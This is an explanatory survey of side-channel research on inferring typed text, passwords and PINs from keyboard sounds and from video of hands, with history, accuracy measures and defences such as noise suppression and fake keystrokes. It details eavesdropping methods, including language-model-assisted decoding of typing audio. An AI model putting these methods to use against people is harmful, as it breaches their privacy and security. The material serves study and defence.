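# What can be inferred about people and secrets from passive audio and video alone

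## How a recording gives away more than it was made to record

Audio and video recordings hold more information than the people who make them intend. A microphone set up to record speech also picks up typing, room echo and mains hum. A camera aimed at a face also captures hands, posture and small changes in light. Since the early 2000s, researchers in computer security, speech science and computer vision have tested how well they can use this extra information to infer what people typed, who they are, how old they are and whether they are ill. The results vary greatly with what is being inferred and with the recording conditions.

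Researchers have tried to learn much more from the sound of an ordinary video call than what the caller says. Compagno, Lain and colleagues (2016), in *Don't Skype & Type! Acoustic Eavesdropping in Voice-Over-IP*, tried to work out from the transmitted sound alone which keys the other party had pressed. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of leaks through sound, describe attempts to recognise a caller's room from its echo, locate where a recording was made from the trace that the electricity grid leaves in it, identify the individual microphone that made it, and reconstruct the picture on a screen from the faint noise of the display's power supply.

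Kröger, Lutz and Raschke (2020) write in *Privacy Implications of Voice and Speech Analysis* that a voice can carry signs of the speaker's identity, personality, geographical origin, emotion, drunkenness, sleepiness, age, gender, health and socioeconomic status. Rahman, Thiombiano and Larson (2026) note in *Why Voice Privacy Researchers Should Worry About Attribute Inference?* that most research on voice privacy has concentrated on hiding who is speaking, which does not by itself hide the other traits. Video can also reveal text typed on a keypad that is out of view. *PILOT* (2019), a study of passwords and PINs on video, cites earlier work that recovered such text from footage of the back of a hand holding a phone.

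Some of these attempts succeeded far better than others. Few people seem to think about such inferences when they switch on a microphone. In the survey behind *Personal information inference from voice recordings*, 42.5% of participants had never considered that someone could infer personal information from speech, and another 28.4% had done so only rarely.

### Side channels and passive observation

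A side channel is a physical trace, such as sound or movement, that reveals information nobody meant its source to send. Wang and colleagues found that security researchers' definitions of the term conflicted, and proposed a simpler one in which information leaks accidentally through a medium not designed for communication. Their survey covers machines and how people handle them, so its standard example is the sound of a keyboard. The definition needs a small adjustment for speech because a speaker means to send the words, so the side channel is whatever else the voice conveys.

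Passive observation means recording what is already audible or visible, without sending out signals or touching the device or the person. This makes it different from hacking. A keylogger, for example, is a program that reads keystrokes from inside the computer, so it needs access to the machine. In the experiments of Compagno and colleagues, both parties to a call ran unmodified software, and the eavesdropper only kept the audio.

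Passive recording also differs from active sensing, in which the observer sends energy into the scene and studies what comes back. In the SonarSnoop attack, malicious software made a phone emit sound too high for people to hear, and echoes from the user's moving finger revealed the unlock pattern. Because the user revealed the pattern unintentionally, Wang and colleagues classify this as an active side channel. In a covert channel, the leak is deliberate. For example, a compromised program on a secure computer might vary the fan's speed to send a code that an accomplice can hear. Playing inaudible commands to a voice assistant is signal injection rather than a side channel, because it sends information into the device and need not get any out.

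In a 2023 draft of their survey, Wang and colleagues define a side channel as a function S that takes the system's confidential input I and the attacker's influence M and produces an observation O. The attacker sees O and tries to infer I. In the passive case, M is empty. According to the draft, an active attacker can provoke a stronger leak but risks discovery, since the target may notice the ultrasound or vibration. A passive attacker sends nothing the target could notice, but is limited to what the scene already gives off.

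### From cipher rooms to published papers

Intelligence services encountered side channels decades before universities did. Much of the public record on the American side comes from *TEMPEST*, an internal article that the US National Security Agency has since declassified with heavy redactions. Schneier (2009), in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, attributes it to Jeffrey Friedman and dates it to summer 1972.

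In 1943, a researcher at a Bell laboratory noticed that an oscilloscope across the room jumped each time a military cipher device advanced a step, and found that he could read the secret message from the jumps. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this electrical leak mattered outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up in a building about 80 feet from a working cipher centre in New York. They recorded for an hour and handed over about 75% of the text three or four hours later. The Army warned its commanders, but after the war the files were lost or destroyed. The CIA rediscovered the effect in 1951. According to the historian Aldrich, the rediscovery prompted the British government to create a body devoted solely to communications security.

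Sound came next, around 1955. NSA's analysts judged most acoustic leaks hard to exploit from outside the room, because even a sheet of paper between a keyboard and the microphone was usually enough to spoil the recording. Leaks were easier to exploit from inside the room, and acoustic tiles helped the eavesdropper by removing echoes. The analysts were disturbed that ordinary microphones, probably planted to overhear conversation, also picked up the cipher machines well enough to exploit. Such microphones had turned up in Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow. The article gives a telephone left off the hook as an example of a way in, and a laptop on a video call provides much the same access.

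In Britain's best-known case, the security service MI5 recorded the sound of the Egyptian embassy's Hagelin cipher machines in 1956 to discover their settings. Crypto Museum's *Peter Wright* lists the operation, codenamed ENGULF, in the career of the MI5 scientist of that name, and the familiar version comes from his memoir *Spycatcher*. Wright is not a perfect witness, since Crypto Museum points out that FBI papers released much later contradict his claim that the Americans did not understand a Soviet bug he had helped to examine. The operation fits what the American analysts were finding at the time, but its details rest heavily on his recollection.

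Little of this reached the open literature. A 1982 NSA manual, now partly public, notes that the sounds of keyboards, printers and relays can reveal secrets, and refers to documents that were still classified when Wang and colleagues wrote their draft. Published research started with printers in 1991, when Briol showed that the noise of a dot-matrix printer carries substantial information about the text it prints. In 2001 a group at Berkeley found that the intervals between keystrokes reveal some information about which keys a person pressed. They took the timing from network traffic instead of sound, and estimated that it gave about a fifty-fold advantage in guessing a password. Asonov and Agrawal's *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations* opened the field in 2004 by using a neural network to distinguish the keys of computer keyboards, telephones and cash machines by sound. The same year Adi Shamir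 and colleagues announced that a computer sounds different when it works with different encryption keys, though researchers did not extract a whole key that way until 2014.

### From a faint trace to a ranked list

The methods use different equipment and mathematics, but they share a pattern. A hidden fact changes a physical signal, which picks up noise on its way to the recorder. The analyst summarises the recorded signal as a set of numbers, called features, and a model uses them to rank the possible answers.

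With a keyboard, the hidden fact is which key the typist pressed. Asonov and Agrawal traced the difference in sound between keys to the plate beneath them, which, like a drum, sounds slightly different depending on where it is struck. The noise is voices, traffic and the compression of a phone call. The features might describe how the energy of each click is spread across low and high pitches, and the model outputs a list of keys from most to least likely. When the task is to infer age from a voice, the hidden fact is the speaker's age in years, the signal is how the voice has changed with age, and the noise includes the effects of a heavy cold.

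Mathematicians call the task of inferring a cause from its effect an inverse problem, and Wang and colleagues argue that every side channel contains one. Medical scanners also solve inverse problems when they work out the inside of a body from measurements made outside it. In both cases, the difficulty is that several causes can produce nearly the same effect, so the measurement alone may not be enough to identify the right one.

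What helps to settle it is knowledge from outside the recording. The rule for combining the two is Bayes' rule:

P(answer | recording) = P(recording | answer) × P(answer) ÷ P(recording)

The left side is the probability of an answer after the analyst has examined the recording. The first term on the right measures how well the recording fits that answer. The second is the prior, the probability of the answer before the examination. The division only scales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

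In a simplified example, someone has typed "th", and the next key is either "e" or "r", which are neighbours on the keyboard. The sound fits "r" better, by 0.6 to 0.4, but in English "e" is much more likely after "th", say by 0.9 to 0.1. Multiplying the two figures for each letter gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "e" and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for "r". Dividing 0.36 by the total, 0.42, gives "e" a probability of about 86%, even though the sound alone fits "r" better.

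If the same click had come from a random password, where the earlier letters don't help predict the next one, the prior would be even and the best answer would be "r", at 60%. The same recording can thus support different conclusions depending on what else the analyst knows. In the toy case, an analyst who had never heard the recording would have said "e" with 90% confidence and would usually have been right. A high score may therefore overstate how much the recording contributed, and a fair test has to compare it with the score the prior achieves by itself.

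Uncertainty is measured in bits, and each bit of information halves the number of equally likely answers. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities, which take about 13.3 halvings to reduce to one, so a random PIN holds 13.3 bits. Three different guesses at it succeed 0.03% of the time. If a video rules out all but 100 of the possibilities, it has supplied half of the bits, about 6.6, and three guesses now succeed 3% of the time, a hundredfold increase, even though the PIN is still unknown. People do not choose PINs at random, so the real starting figure is lower than 13.3. Bits from independent clues add up, so several weak clues can together amount to a strong one, but no analysis can extract information that the recording does not contain.

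### With and without labelled recordings

The direct way to teach a model which sound belongs to which key is to train it on recordings labelled with the keys pressed. Asonov and Agrawal did this, but an eavesdropper seldom has a recording of the target typing a known text on the same keyboard.

Compagno and colleagues tested three levels of access to labelled examples. In the easiest case, the eavesdropper has a few labelled examples of each letter from the target's own machine, which the target can supply unknowingly by sending a chat message during the call. In the middle case, the examples come from the same person typing on another machine of the same type. In the hardest case, the eavesdropper has only earlier recordings of other people using the same model of laptop.

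The alternative is to do without labels. In 2005 Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar showed that a recording of about fifteen minutes of someone typing English was enough to work out what was typed, a result that *Acoustic Snooping on Typed Information*, a post from CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre, explained to a general audience. The method is like solving a newspaper cryptogram. The computer sorts the clicks into groups that sound alike, before any group has been matched to a letter. Then, instead of labels, it uses a prior over English text to find the assignment of letters to groups that turns the sequence into plausible English.

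A better model of the language therefore makes it possible to recover text from less typing, without a better microphone. *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text* (Okada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) keeps several candidate letters for each group of sounds and uses a modern language model to choose among them in context. From 150 keystrokes, or half a minute of brisk typing, its reconstructions scored 0.941 on average, where 1 is a perfect copy. Two older decoding methods scored 0.397 and 0.311 in the same comparison, even with a language model correcting their output afterwards.

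The method works only if the secret resembles language. Okada and colleagues do not attempt random passwords or card numbers, which lack the context it relies on. To recover those, an analyst still needs labels or some physical regularity that can replace them.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Published results use several measures that are easy to misread. Top-n accuracy is the share of cases in which the right answer is among the first n guesses. With some knowledge of the typist and the keyboard, Compagno and colleagues reached a top-5 accuracy of 91.7% for a single random key. Random guessing among 26 letters would score 19%, so the result is strong, but it does not mean the method identified nine keys in ten. Errors also accumulate over a string. A method that gets each character right 90% of the time, independently, gets all ten characters of a password right only about 35% of the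 time.

Systems that recognise people are usually judged by rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the top match from a set of known people is the right person. A system that puts the right name first in 80 of 100 searches has a rank-1 accuracy of 80%. Random guessing would score 1% on a set of 100 people and 10% on a set of ten, so the figure means little without the size of the set. It also assumes that the person is in the set. A system that always returns its best match will wrongly identify a stranger as one of the known people.

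The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a test detects a condition such as an illness. It is the chance that a random person with the condition scores higher on the test than a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 0.8 means the person with the condition scores higher in eight out of ten such pairs, and 1 is perfect.

That may be less useful than it sounds, because the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, which is how common the condition is in the group being tested. Suppose a voice test flags 90% of the people with some illness and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 people with a base rate of 1%, it flags 90 who are ill and 990 who are not, so about one flag in twelve is right. In a clinic where 30% of the patients have the illness, about four flags in five are right. This is Bayes' rule again, with the base rate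 as the prior.

A model can also score well for the wrong reason. A confounder is something linked to both the recording and the answer that makes a model look better than it is. Age is a common one. If the patients in a study are mostly old and the healthy volunteers mostly young, a model can score well by detecting age without learning anything about the disease. Recording conditions can also be a confounder, for example if a team records its patients in a clinic and its volunteers at home. Among the experiments that Wang and colleagues survey, one traced 98% of audio samples to the device that had recorded them, and another recognised the caller's room with an accuracy of 60% to 88%. A model meant to detect illness could pick up the same traces of device and room, and learn to recognise the clinic instead.

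The remaining question about any result is how well the model generalises to people, devices and places absent from its training data. A system that reads one person's typing on one laptop may fail when someone else types on it. In one keyboard study in the survey, recovery fell significantly when the typing style in the test differed from the style in training. Wang and colleagues write that many experiments across the field took place under strict laboratory conditions, that researchers often left out details others would need to repeat them, and that too few checked whether the results hold in ordinary surroundings. They also conclude that a fair numerical comparison of the published attacks is not feasible, even for someone who rebuilds every one from scratch.

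## Recovering typed text from the sound of a keyboard

### Why keys sound different

A keystroke makes several small sounds in quick succession as the cap goes down, the switch underneath gives way, the cap strikes the body of the keyboard, and the key springs back with a softer click. In the master's thesis *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, Maurya (2026) attributes the differences between keys largely to the route the vibration takes through the case, which varies with the key's position. Neighbouring keys share much of the route and sound alike, so a model that gets a key wrong often picks the one next to it. The space bar differs so much from the letter keys in size and shape that Okada and colleagues could pick it out by ear.

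Maurya writes a recorded keystroke as

x = h ∗ s

where s is the sound of the key itself and h is the colouring that the keyboard's case, the microphone and the room add to it. The star stands for convolution, the operation by which a cathedral adds its echo to a voice. The identity of the key lies in s, but the recording contains only x. As long as the keyboard, microphone and room stay the same, h stays the same too, and a model can learn the coloured sounds as they are. On another keyboard the same key produces a different x, and what the model has learned may no longer apply.

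### From labelled recordings to 95% per key

The simplest way to deal with h is to hold it constant by training and testing on the same keyboard. *Practical Acoustic Eavesdropping On Typed Passphrases* (Fürst and Aßmuth, 2025) reports that Asonov and Agrawal's 2004 neural network identified the correct key out of 30 in 79% of cases, and included it in its first three guesses in 88%, on the thick plastic keyboards typical of the time. *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards* (Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad, 2023) notes in its review of the field that two later groups could not reproduce the result with their own neural networks.

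The cryptogram method that Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar introduced in 2005 needs no labels. After a first pass, the computer used the text it had decoded as labels to train an ordinary classifier, then went over the recording again to improve the result. Fürst and Aßmuth report that the method recovered at best 96% of the characters, from a ten-minute recording.

Deep learning then identified single keys more accurately. Harrison and colleagues turned the sound of each keystroke into a chart of which pitches sounded when, and trained an image-recognition network on these charts. It identified 95% of keys recorded by a nearby phone and 93% of keys recorded through Zoom. The 95% was the highest accuracy anyone had reported without using a language model.

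The researchers tested the model under favourable conditions. They pressed each of 36 keys (the letters and digits) on one laptop 25 times in a row, rather than typing words. They tested the model on 180 of the 900 presses, so 95% accuracy means nine mistakes, and in five of those the model chose a key next to the right one. The difference in accuracy between the phone and Zoom recordings is about four presses. The researchers recorded each key separately and took the training and test presses from the same recordings, so anything peculiar to one recording, such as a change in the background hum, could have helped the model identify the key.

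The Zoom figure needs even more caution. The meeting had only one participant, and Zoom saved the sound on the same laptop, so the audio was never sent to another caller. The model's accuracy also depended on how the researchers divided their data. It reached 96% on the key presses set aside for tuning when they divided the data randomly, but they could not get it above 52% when they divided the data so that every key appeared in equal proportion. They suggest that Zoom's noise reduction may have affected some keys more than others.

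Recognition also depends on how a person types. In an earlier experiment that Harrison and colleagues describe, it fell from 64% to 40% when the typist touch-typed.

### Letting a language model weigh uncertain letters

Okada and colleagues also used no labelled recordings, from the target laptop or any other. On each of four laptops, someone typed three business-like emails of about 430 characters while a phone beside it recorded the sound.

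The researchers scored each reconstruction by counting the fewest single-character changes needed to turn it into the original, dividing that count by the length of the text, and subtracting the result from 1. The mean score of 0.941 from 150 keystrokes therefore corresponds to about nine wrong, missing or extra characters. Unrelated English passages also score above zero because they share common letters in similar places, so a score of 0.2 or 0.3 means the reconstruction failed.

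The two older decoders in the comparison received the same sounds, already sorted into the same kind of groups. One used letter statistics, following Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar, and the other matched groups of sounds to dictionary words. A large language model then corrected the output of both. The table gives mean scores over the twelve recordings, and its middle rows show two reduced versions of the new method.

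| Method | 150 keystrokes | 200 keystrokes | 400 keystrokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary decoder, then correction | 0.311 | 0.380 | 0.407 |
| Letter-statistics decoder, then correction | 0.397 | 0.470 | 0.732 |
| Weighing uncertain letters, one pass | 0.527 | 0.648 | 0.815 |
| Weighing uncertain letters, repeated passes | 0.599 | 0.713 | 0.883 |
| Complete method, with a large language model in the loop | 0.941 | 0.977 | about 0.98 |

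Correcting the text after decoding works poorly because the older decoders keep only one letter per click. Suppose someone types "made", and the first click fits "n" slightly better than its neighbour "m" and fits no other letter. The decoder outputs "nade", which gives a language model no good basis for choosing "made" over "fade", "wade" or "node". If the decoder instead passes on both candidates, say "n" at 0.55 and "m" at 0.45, the language model can settle on "made", because "nade" is not an English word, the first click rules out "fade" and "wade", and the clear "a" rules out "node".

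Identifying one word helps with the rest of the text because clicks that sound alike probably come from the same key. Once the program has used context to identify a word as "made", every other click that sounds like the word's first click is more likely to be an "m", and the words around those clicks become easier to identify. The program repeats this process many times. It uses a small language model, trained to predict single characters, to weigh the candidates. A large general-purpose model then corrects the result, and the program uses the passages on which the two models roughly agree as labels for the next round.

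The middle rows of the table are the best evidence that the weighing itself helps. Without a large model, a single pass scored 0.527 from 150 keystrokes, more than either older decoder reached with a large model correcting its output. The comparison is imperfect because the small model also predicts English better than the statistics inside the older decoders do. Most of the remaining gain, from 0.599 to 0.941, came from putting the large model inside the loop, where its corrections could change how the program interpreted the sounds. The older decoders' low scores were therefore due to weak decoding rather than a lack of information in the sound.

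The method fails when it has too little text to work with. With 100 keystrokes, the complete version scored only 0.442, and results varied widely between recordings. Increasing the sample to 150 keystrokes turned the recovered text from unreadable into readable with a few errors.

The method is also limited to English prose, and the texts in the main experiments contained only lower-case letters, spaces, commas and full stops. A separate test on one recording added capitals and corrections. The program detected all 12 presses and 12 releases of the Shift key and all 23 uses of Backspace, with three false alarms, and the final text scored 0.972.

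Another condition is that keystrokes must not overlap. In Okada and colleagues' further recordings, the typical gap between keystrokes was about a third of a second. Fürst and Aßmuth cite a study of 168,000 volunteers in which every group of typists, from slow to fast, pressed the next key before releasing the last at least 19% of the time. Fürst and Aßmuth asked their own participants not to do this. Okada and colleagues' procedure was also not fully automatic, since a person checked and adjusted the keystrokes the program had detected and picked out one press of the space bar by listening.

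### Calls, background noise and masking sounds

The same group tried the method on harder recordings. They picked up vibrations from three metres away along a shared desk and from the other side of a wall, and recorded typing as another participant would hear it in Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Zoom calls. Scores generally reached about 0.9 with 150 to 250 keystrokes, although one laptop needed more on Google Meet.

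The researchers turned off noise suppression, the software that removes background sounds from speech, for the calls. They argue that this is realistic because some users turn it off and some services offer the stronger versions only to paying customers. They accept that strong suppression makes the attack less practical and recommend turning it on by default.

The evidence for noise suppression as a defence is encouraging but indirect. Fürst and Aßmuth had to discard some samples because participants' microphones had removed the keystrokes, an effect the study had not set out to test. Harrison and colleagues set Zoom's suppression to its lowest level because they could not turn it off, and the clicks still varied so much in loudness that they were hard to isolate. None of these three studies measured how much text can be recovered with suppression at full strength.

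Ordinary call processing alone makes keystrokes somewhat harder to identify. Maurya compared local recordings with recordings that had passed through the three call services. On keyboards absent from the training data, the best model's accuracy for single keys fell from 61.7% to 50.9%. Harrison and colleagues reached 93% in their Zoom experiment, but their model had been trained on the same keyboard and the audio never left the laptop.

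Adding noise is another possible defence, but the kind of noise matters. Okada and colleagues played sounds from a loudspeaker while someone typed one email on one laptop. A steady hiss at 60 decibels, about as loud as conversation, left the scores for the desk and call recordings at 0.97 or above. With a babble of voices at the same level, the desk recording scored below 0.4 at every length they tried, while the call recording scored 0.230 with 200 keystrokes but 0.970 with 300. In the recording made through the wall, 50 decibels of either noise kept every score below 0.32.

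Harrison and colleagues report that an earlier study of masking typing sounds during calls found fake keystrokes more effective than white noise, because software is good at removing white noise. Fake keystrokes resemble real ones, so a filter cannot easily separate the two. Harrison and colleagues suggest that call software should add fake keystrokes only when it detects typing, so that listeners don't hear them constantly.

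A defence can also work against some methods but not others. Compagno and colleagues tried slightly distorting the sound of each keystroke before transmission. Harrison and colleagues report that this reduced accuracy to chance when the eavesdropper's model used one standard way of describing sounds, but only slightly when it used another. Muting the microphone while typing avoids the problem, at least when only the call is using the microphone.

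### Learning the keyboard instead of the key

The high scores for single keys don't show how well a model works on a keyboard that was not in its training data. *DECKER* (Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with HEAR, a new collection of recordings of more than 10,000 keystrokes by 53 people on 37 laptop keyboards. The recordings were made with a separate microphone, with the laptop's own microphone and through a call.

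They first tested four ordinary deep-learning models. The models identified between 88.5% and 95.3% of keys on keyboards in the training data, but only 47.9% to 58.1% on unfamiliar keyboards, a loss of 37 to 41 percentage points. Combining two models raised accuracy slightly, but the best combination reached only 66.2%.

In terms of Maurya's formula, the models had learned h along with s. This helps during training, because a model that can identify the keyboard can apply what it has learned about that keyboard's keys, but it doesn't help on a new keyboard. Maurya and colleagues tested this explanation by training a second, simple model to identify the keyboard from the first model's internal representation of each sound. It was right 94.2% of the time.

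Their own system, DECKER, tries to describe each keystroke's sound in a way that identifies the key but not the keyboard. It first passes the sound through a filter that learns to remove a keyboard's characteristic colouring. The training data also includes sounds with artificial colouring, which stand in for keyboards that nobody recorded. Training penalises the model whenever its description reveals the keyboard, and rewards it for producing similar descriptions of the same key on two keyboards.

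DECKER identified 98.9% of keys on familiar keyboards and 81.3% on unfamiliar ones, which cut the gap to 17.6 points. Without the filter, accuracy on unfamiliar keyboards was 63.7%. The filter also reduced the simple model's accuracy at identifying the keyboard to 21.7%, which is good evidence that DECKER improved for the intended reason.

The test gave DECKER some help that an eavesdropper would not have. The collection software logged the exact time of every keystroke, so DECKER did not have to find the clicks in the recording. When the researchers shifted those times at random by up to 30 milliseconds, accuracy fell to 69.6%. Everyone also typed the same paragraph, so at each point in the text the next key was the same for every typist. The slice of sound around each click could include part of the next one, so the model may have had some unintended help from the text.

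The shared paragraph matters more for reconstructing whole sentences. DECKER alone got 42.6% of sentences exactly right, and using GPT-4 to choose among its candidate letters raised that to 72.8%. But the paragraph began with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which appears often in the text that language models are trained on, so an ordinary email would be a harder test.

The 42.6% is also odd because, if DECKER got each character right 81.3% of the time, independently, a 40-character sentence would come out perfect only about once in 4,000 attempts. Unless the sentences were very short, the mistakes must have been very unevenly spread, with some recordings almost clean and others poor. The 81.3% average may therefore be a poor measure of how exposed any one person is.

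Background noise can make a model fail, much as a new keyboard can. Przybytniowska, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, in *Deep Learning for Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards. Sterile vs. Noisy Environments*, recorded typing on one laptop in a quiet home, beside an open window, near a washing machine and near a dishwasher. A model trained only on the quiet recordings identified 87.57% of keys in quiet and 13.48% in noise. A model trained only on the noisy recordings adapted much better to the other condition, identifying 71.01% of keys in quiet.

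Okada and colleagues' method largely avoids the problem of the unfamiliar keyboard. It compares the clicks in one recording only with each other, and they all share the same h, so the colouring can't mislead it. But it needs text that a language model can predict. DECKER learns what each key sounds like and can in principle read any string, but its accuracy depends on how well that knowledge transfers.

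### Passphrases and random passwords

Random passwords have no predictable patterns to help correct mistakes in the recovered text. Maurya and colleagues measured how much this matters using three kinds of password. One imitated people's habits, with familiar patterns and common substitutions, and had an estimated 28 to 34 bits of entropy. The other two were random strings with 52 to 92 bits. Adding a language model to DECKER raised the share of passwords it recovered exactly by 8 to 12 percentage points for the human-like passwords, but by no more than 2 or 3 points for the random ones.

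Maurya's thesis shows the same split between ordinary text and random strings in a different system, which reads continuous typing from calls. With no language model, the system got 31.2% of the characters in random strings wrong. When Maurya gave a language model more weight, the error rate fell to 8.1% for ordinary text but only to about 27.9% for random strings. If errors were independent, a system with a 31.2% error rate would recover a random twelve-character password in full about 1% of the time.

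Passphrases made of random words are harder to predict than prose but easier than random characters, because each word is chosen at random while its letters follow normal spelling. Fürst and Aßmuth tested phrases of three to eight words from a list designed for choosing words with dice. Five rolls pick each word, so the list has 7,776 entries. Each word contributes about 12.9 bits of entropy, which gives a three-word phrase about 39 bits.

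A phrase of this length is too short for letter statistics, so the researchers relied on patterns of repetition. In "level", the first and last sounds match, as do the second and fourth. "Radar" has the same pattern, so the pattern may not be enough to identify a single word. But each letter should make a similar sound in every word of the phrase, so a longer phrase rules out more combinations of words.

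Nine people supplied 223 usable recordings. With one attempt at sorting the sounds, the researchers fully recovered 7 passphrases, and with ten attempts they recovered 19, or 8.5%. Most of the additional recoveries came from the same few people. These figures are generous because the participants had avoided overlapping keystrokes and because the researchers allowed a few wrong letters per word, up to three in a word of seven to nine letters, to imitate the effect of a spelling dictionary.

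Partial recovery is also dangerous. Even a single attempt found some words from every participant. Someone who learns two words of a three-word phrase, and knows the list it came from, has only 7,776 possibilities left to try, which cuts the phrase's entropy from 39 bits to 13.

Przybytniowska and colleagues got a much stronger result than these. They recovered random twelve-character passwords containing capitals, digits and symbols in a mean of 87.76 guesses. Such a password holds about 79 bits of information, so the sound must have supplied almost all of it. Their model ranked the candidates for each keystroke, and the search tried the most probable combinations first.

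The result is consistent with the findings about language models, because the information came from labelled recordings rather than language. The model had identified 92.21% of letters and digits in a test on quiet MacBook recordings, with training and test clicks drawn from the same collections. When the right key is nearly always the model's first or second guess, even a long random string leaves few combinations to try. Compagno and colleagues had already found that keyboard sounds from a Skype call could make guessing random passwords much faster.

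The figure of 87.76 also comes from only five passwords of that length, each typed five times, so a few difficult recordings could change the mean considerably. The lists would be much worse with a keyboard or background noise that the model had not trained on. A login page that locks after a few failed attempts would also stop many searches of this length.

The surest way to protect a password from eavesdroppers is to avoid typing it. Harrison and colleagues note that fingerprint readers and other biometric checks, now common on laptops, remove most of the need to type passwords. A second factor, such as a code on another device, makes a stolen password less useful. If someone must type a password, choosing a random one at least prevents an eavesdropper from using a language model to help guess it.

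Some older advice on preventing these attacks is now outdated. Asonov and Agrawal suggested touchscreens as a silent alternative to keyboards, but later studies inferred text from the sound of taps on a screen, and others have recovered typing from video. In 2023 Harrison and colleagues recommended passwords that mix upper and lower case, partly because no study they had reviewed could detect the release of the Shift key among other keystrokes. Three years later Okada and colleagues detected all 12 releases in their test, though the typed text was prose, where context makes detection easier.

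In 2005, Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar recommended a second authentication factor, but warned that it protects only the login and that an eavesdropper could still recover other text a person types.

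## Recovering PINs and passwords from video of hands and eyes

### What a covered hand still shows

An international standard requires cash machine keypads to make the same beep for every key, so a microphone picks up little that distinguishes one digit from another. The screen shows a dot or an asterisk in place of each digit, and customers are usually advised to cover the keypad with their free hand. But a camera can still record how the typing hand moves to reach each key.

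The keys on a PIN pad are in fixed places, so the position of the hand depends on the key being pressed. A covering hand may hide the fingertips but leave the knuckles or wrist visible, and these move with the fingers. An analyst can use the timing of the beeps and the asterisks on the screen to find the part of the video that shows each press, though neither reveals the digit. A model trained on videos of other people typing known PINs can then estimate the probability of each of the ten digits for each press.

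In *Your PIN is Mine*, Cecconello, Cardaioli and colleagues (2025) filmed people typing on shop payment terminals with a hand covering the keys, and showed that identifying a key depends heavily on how the hand moves to reach it. A 7 typed straight after a 9 was easier to identify than the average key, while a 5 typed straight after another 5 was harder, presumably because the hand hardly moves. Wrong guesses were usually a key next to the correct one, as they are when keys are guessed from the sound of typing.

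How people hold their hands also affects how easily moves between keys can be identified. On the smallest terminal, moves between 0 and the top corners of the keypad were harder to identify than average, probably because people pressed 0 with a thumb already resting near it. On a tilted terminal, everyone typed with one thumb, which had to travel the whole distance, and most of these moves were easier to identify than average.

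### Three guesses at a PIN

Four years earlier, an overlapping team had tested how well covering the typing hand protects a PIN at a cash machine. For *Hand Me Your PIN!* (2021), Cardaioli, Cecconello and colleagues asked 58 people to cover their typing hand while each entered 100 random five-digit PINs on a mock cash machine. They tested their PIN-guessing model only on people whose videos were not in its training data. To get results for four-digit PINs, they dropped the last digit of each five-digit PIN.

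The model found 41% of the four-digit PINs and 30% of the five-digit ones within three guesses, the number most cash machines allow before blocking the card. Three random guesses would find 0.03% and 0.003%. The timing of the presses can't explain the result, since an earlier method that used only the intervals between them found 0.72% of four-digit PINs in three guesses.

One PIN from the test, 73633, shows how the guesses work. The model gave the correct first four digits probabilities of 0.999, 0.979, 0.819 and 0.809. It had no clear favourite for the last digit, with 0.329 for 2, 0.315 for 3 and 0.185 for 6. The probability of a whole PIN is the product of the probabilities of its digits. The first four multiply to 0.648, so the list of guesses began:

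- 73632: 0.648 × 0.329, or about 21%
- 73633: 0.648 × 0.315, or about 20%
- 73636: 0.648 × 0.185, or about 12%

The second guess was right. A test that allowed only one guess would have counted this PIN as a failure, even though the video had narrowed 100,000 possibilities to a few likely ones.

People did much worse than the model. The researchers showed 30 of the clips to 78 viewers, who could pause, slow down and replay them as often as they liked. The viewers guessed 7.92% of the five-digit PINs within three tries, about a quarter of the model's score on those clips. Some had first studied 20 other clips with the PINs supplied, but this made no significant difference. If someone can't read the PIN in such a video by eye, that is little reason to assume a model can't.

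Most of the 58 participants served to train and tune the model, and the 41% and 30% success rates come from a test on only six. When the researchers tested the model on a keypad it had not been trained on, its success on five-digit PINs fell to 11.4%. The two keypads had the same layout, but one was about a centimetre smaller each way, with keys a millimetre further apart and harder to press. This test also involved a different group of 16 people, so the new keypad may not account for the whole drop.

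The 2025 study was larger, with 142 participants (some of whom took part twice) and 13,850 PINs. Its results varied just as widely. The table gives the share of five-digit PINs found within three guesses for each study.

| Who or what guessed | Device | Found within three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Any | 0.003% |
| Human viewers | Cash machine | 7.92% |
| Model | Cash machine, unfamiliar keypad | 11.4% |
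| Model | Smallest shop terminal | 16.8% |
| Model | Cash machine, familiar keypad | 29.7% |
| Model | Tilted shop terminal | about 45% |

For four-digit PINs, the best result was above 50%. A small terminal is harder to read because the hand moves less and covers more of the keys. Cecconello and colleagues also calculated how much uncertainty about the PIN remained after the model analyzed the video. A random five-digit PIN has 16.6 bits of uncertainty, and the model's predictions reduced this to an average of 5.5 bits on the smallest terminal and 2.4 on the tilted one. These figures are calculated from the model's own probabilities, so they measure its confidence and would be just as low if it were confident in the wrong PINs.

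Both teams excluded from their tests anyone who had covered the keypad badly. In the 2021 study, this removed 16 of the 58 participants, even though the researchers had asked everyone to hide the typing hand. The published rates therefore apply to people who cover the keypad well, and the attacks would probably succeed more often against the general public.

Recovery depends on picture quality. Cecconello and colleagues filmed from one metre away and reduced the resolution to simulate greater distances. The success rate hardly changed at the equivalent of two metres, began to fall at four, and dropped below 10% at eight for the two terminals that lay flat. The model failed when they simulated very dark or very bright pictures.

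### Passwords typed on a phone

A password typed on a phone is harder to recover than a PIN. The keyboard has far more keys, they are only millimetres apart, and the same spot on the screen can hold a lowercase letter, a capital, a digit or a symbol depending on which layout is showing.

In the earlier *Towards a General Video-based Keystroke Inference Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues recovered typed text in public settings with a single phone camera and no labelled recordings. Their task was easier because they targeted ordinary prose, which let them use a language model to correct mistakes, and tablets, which have larger keys than phones. In *Watch and Crack*, Orenbach and Wool (2026) tried to recover passwords typed on a phone, using video from a pair of smart glasses. Sixteen people each typed 18 passwords of 8 to 16 characters, nine from a leaked collection and nine from a password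 manager's random generator.

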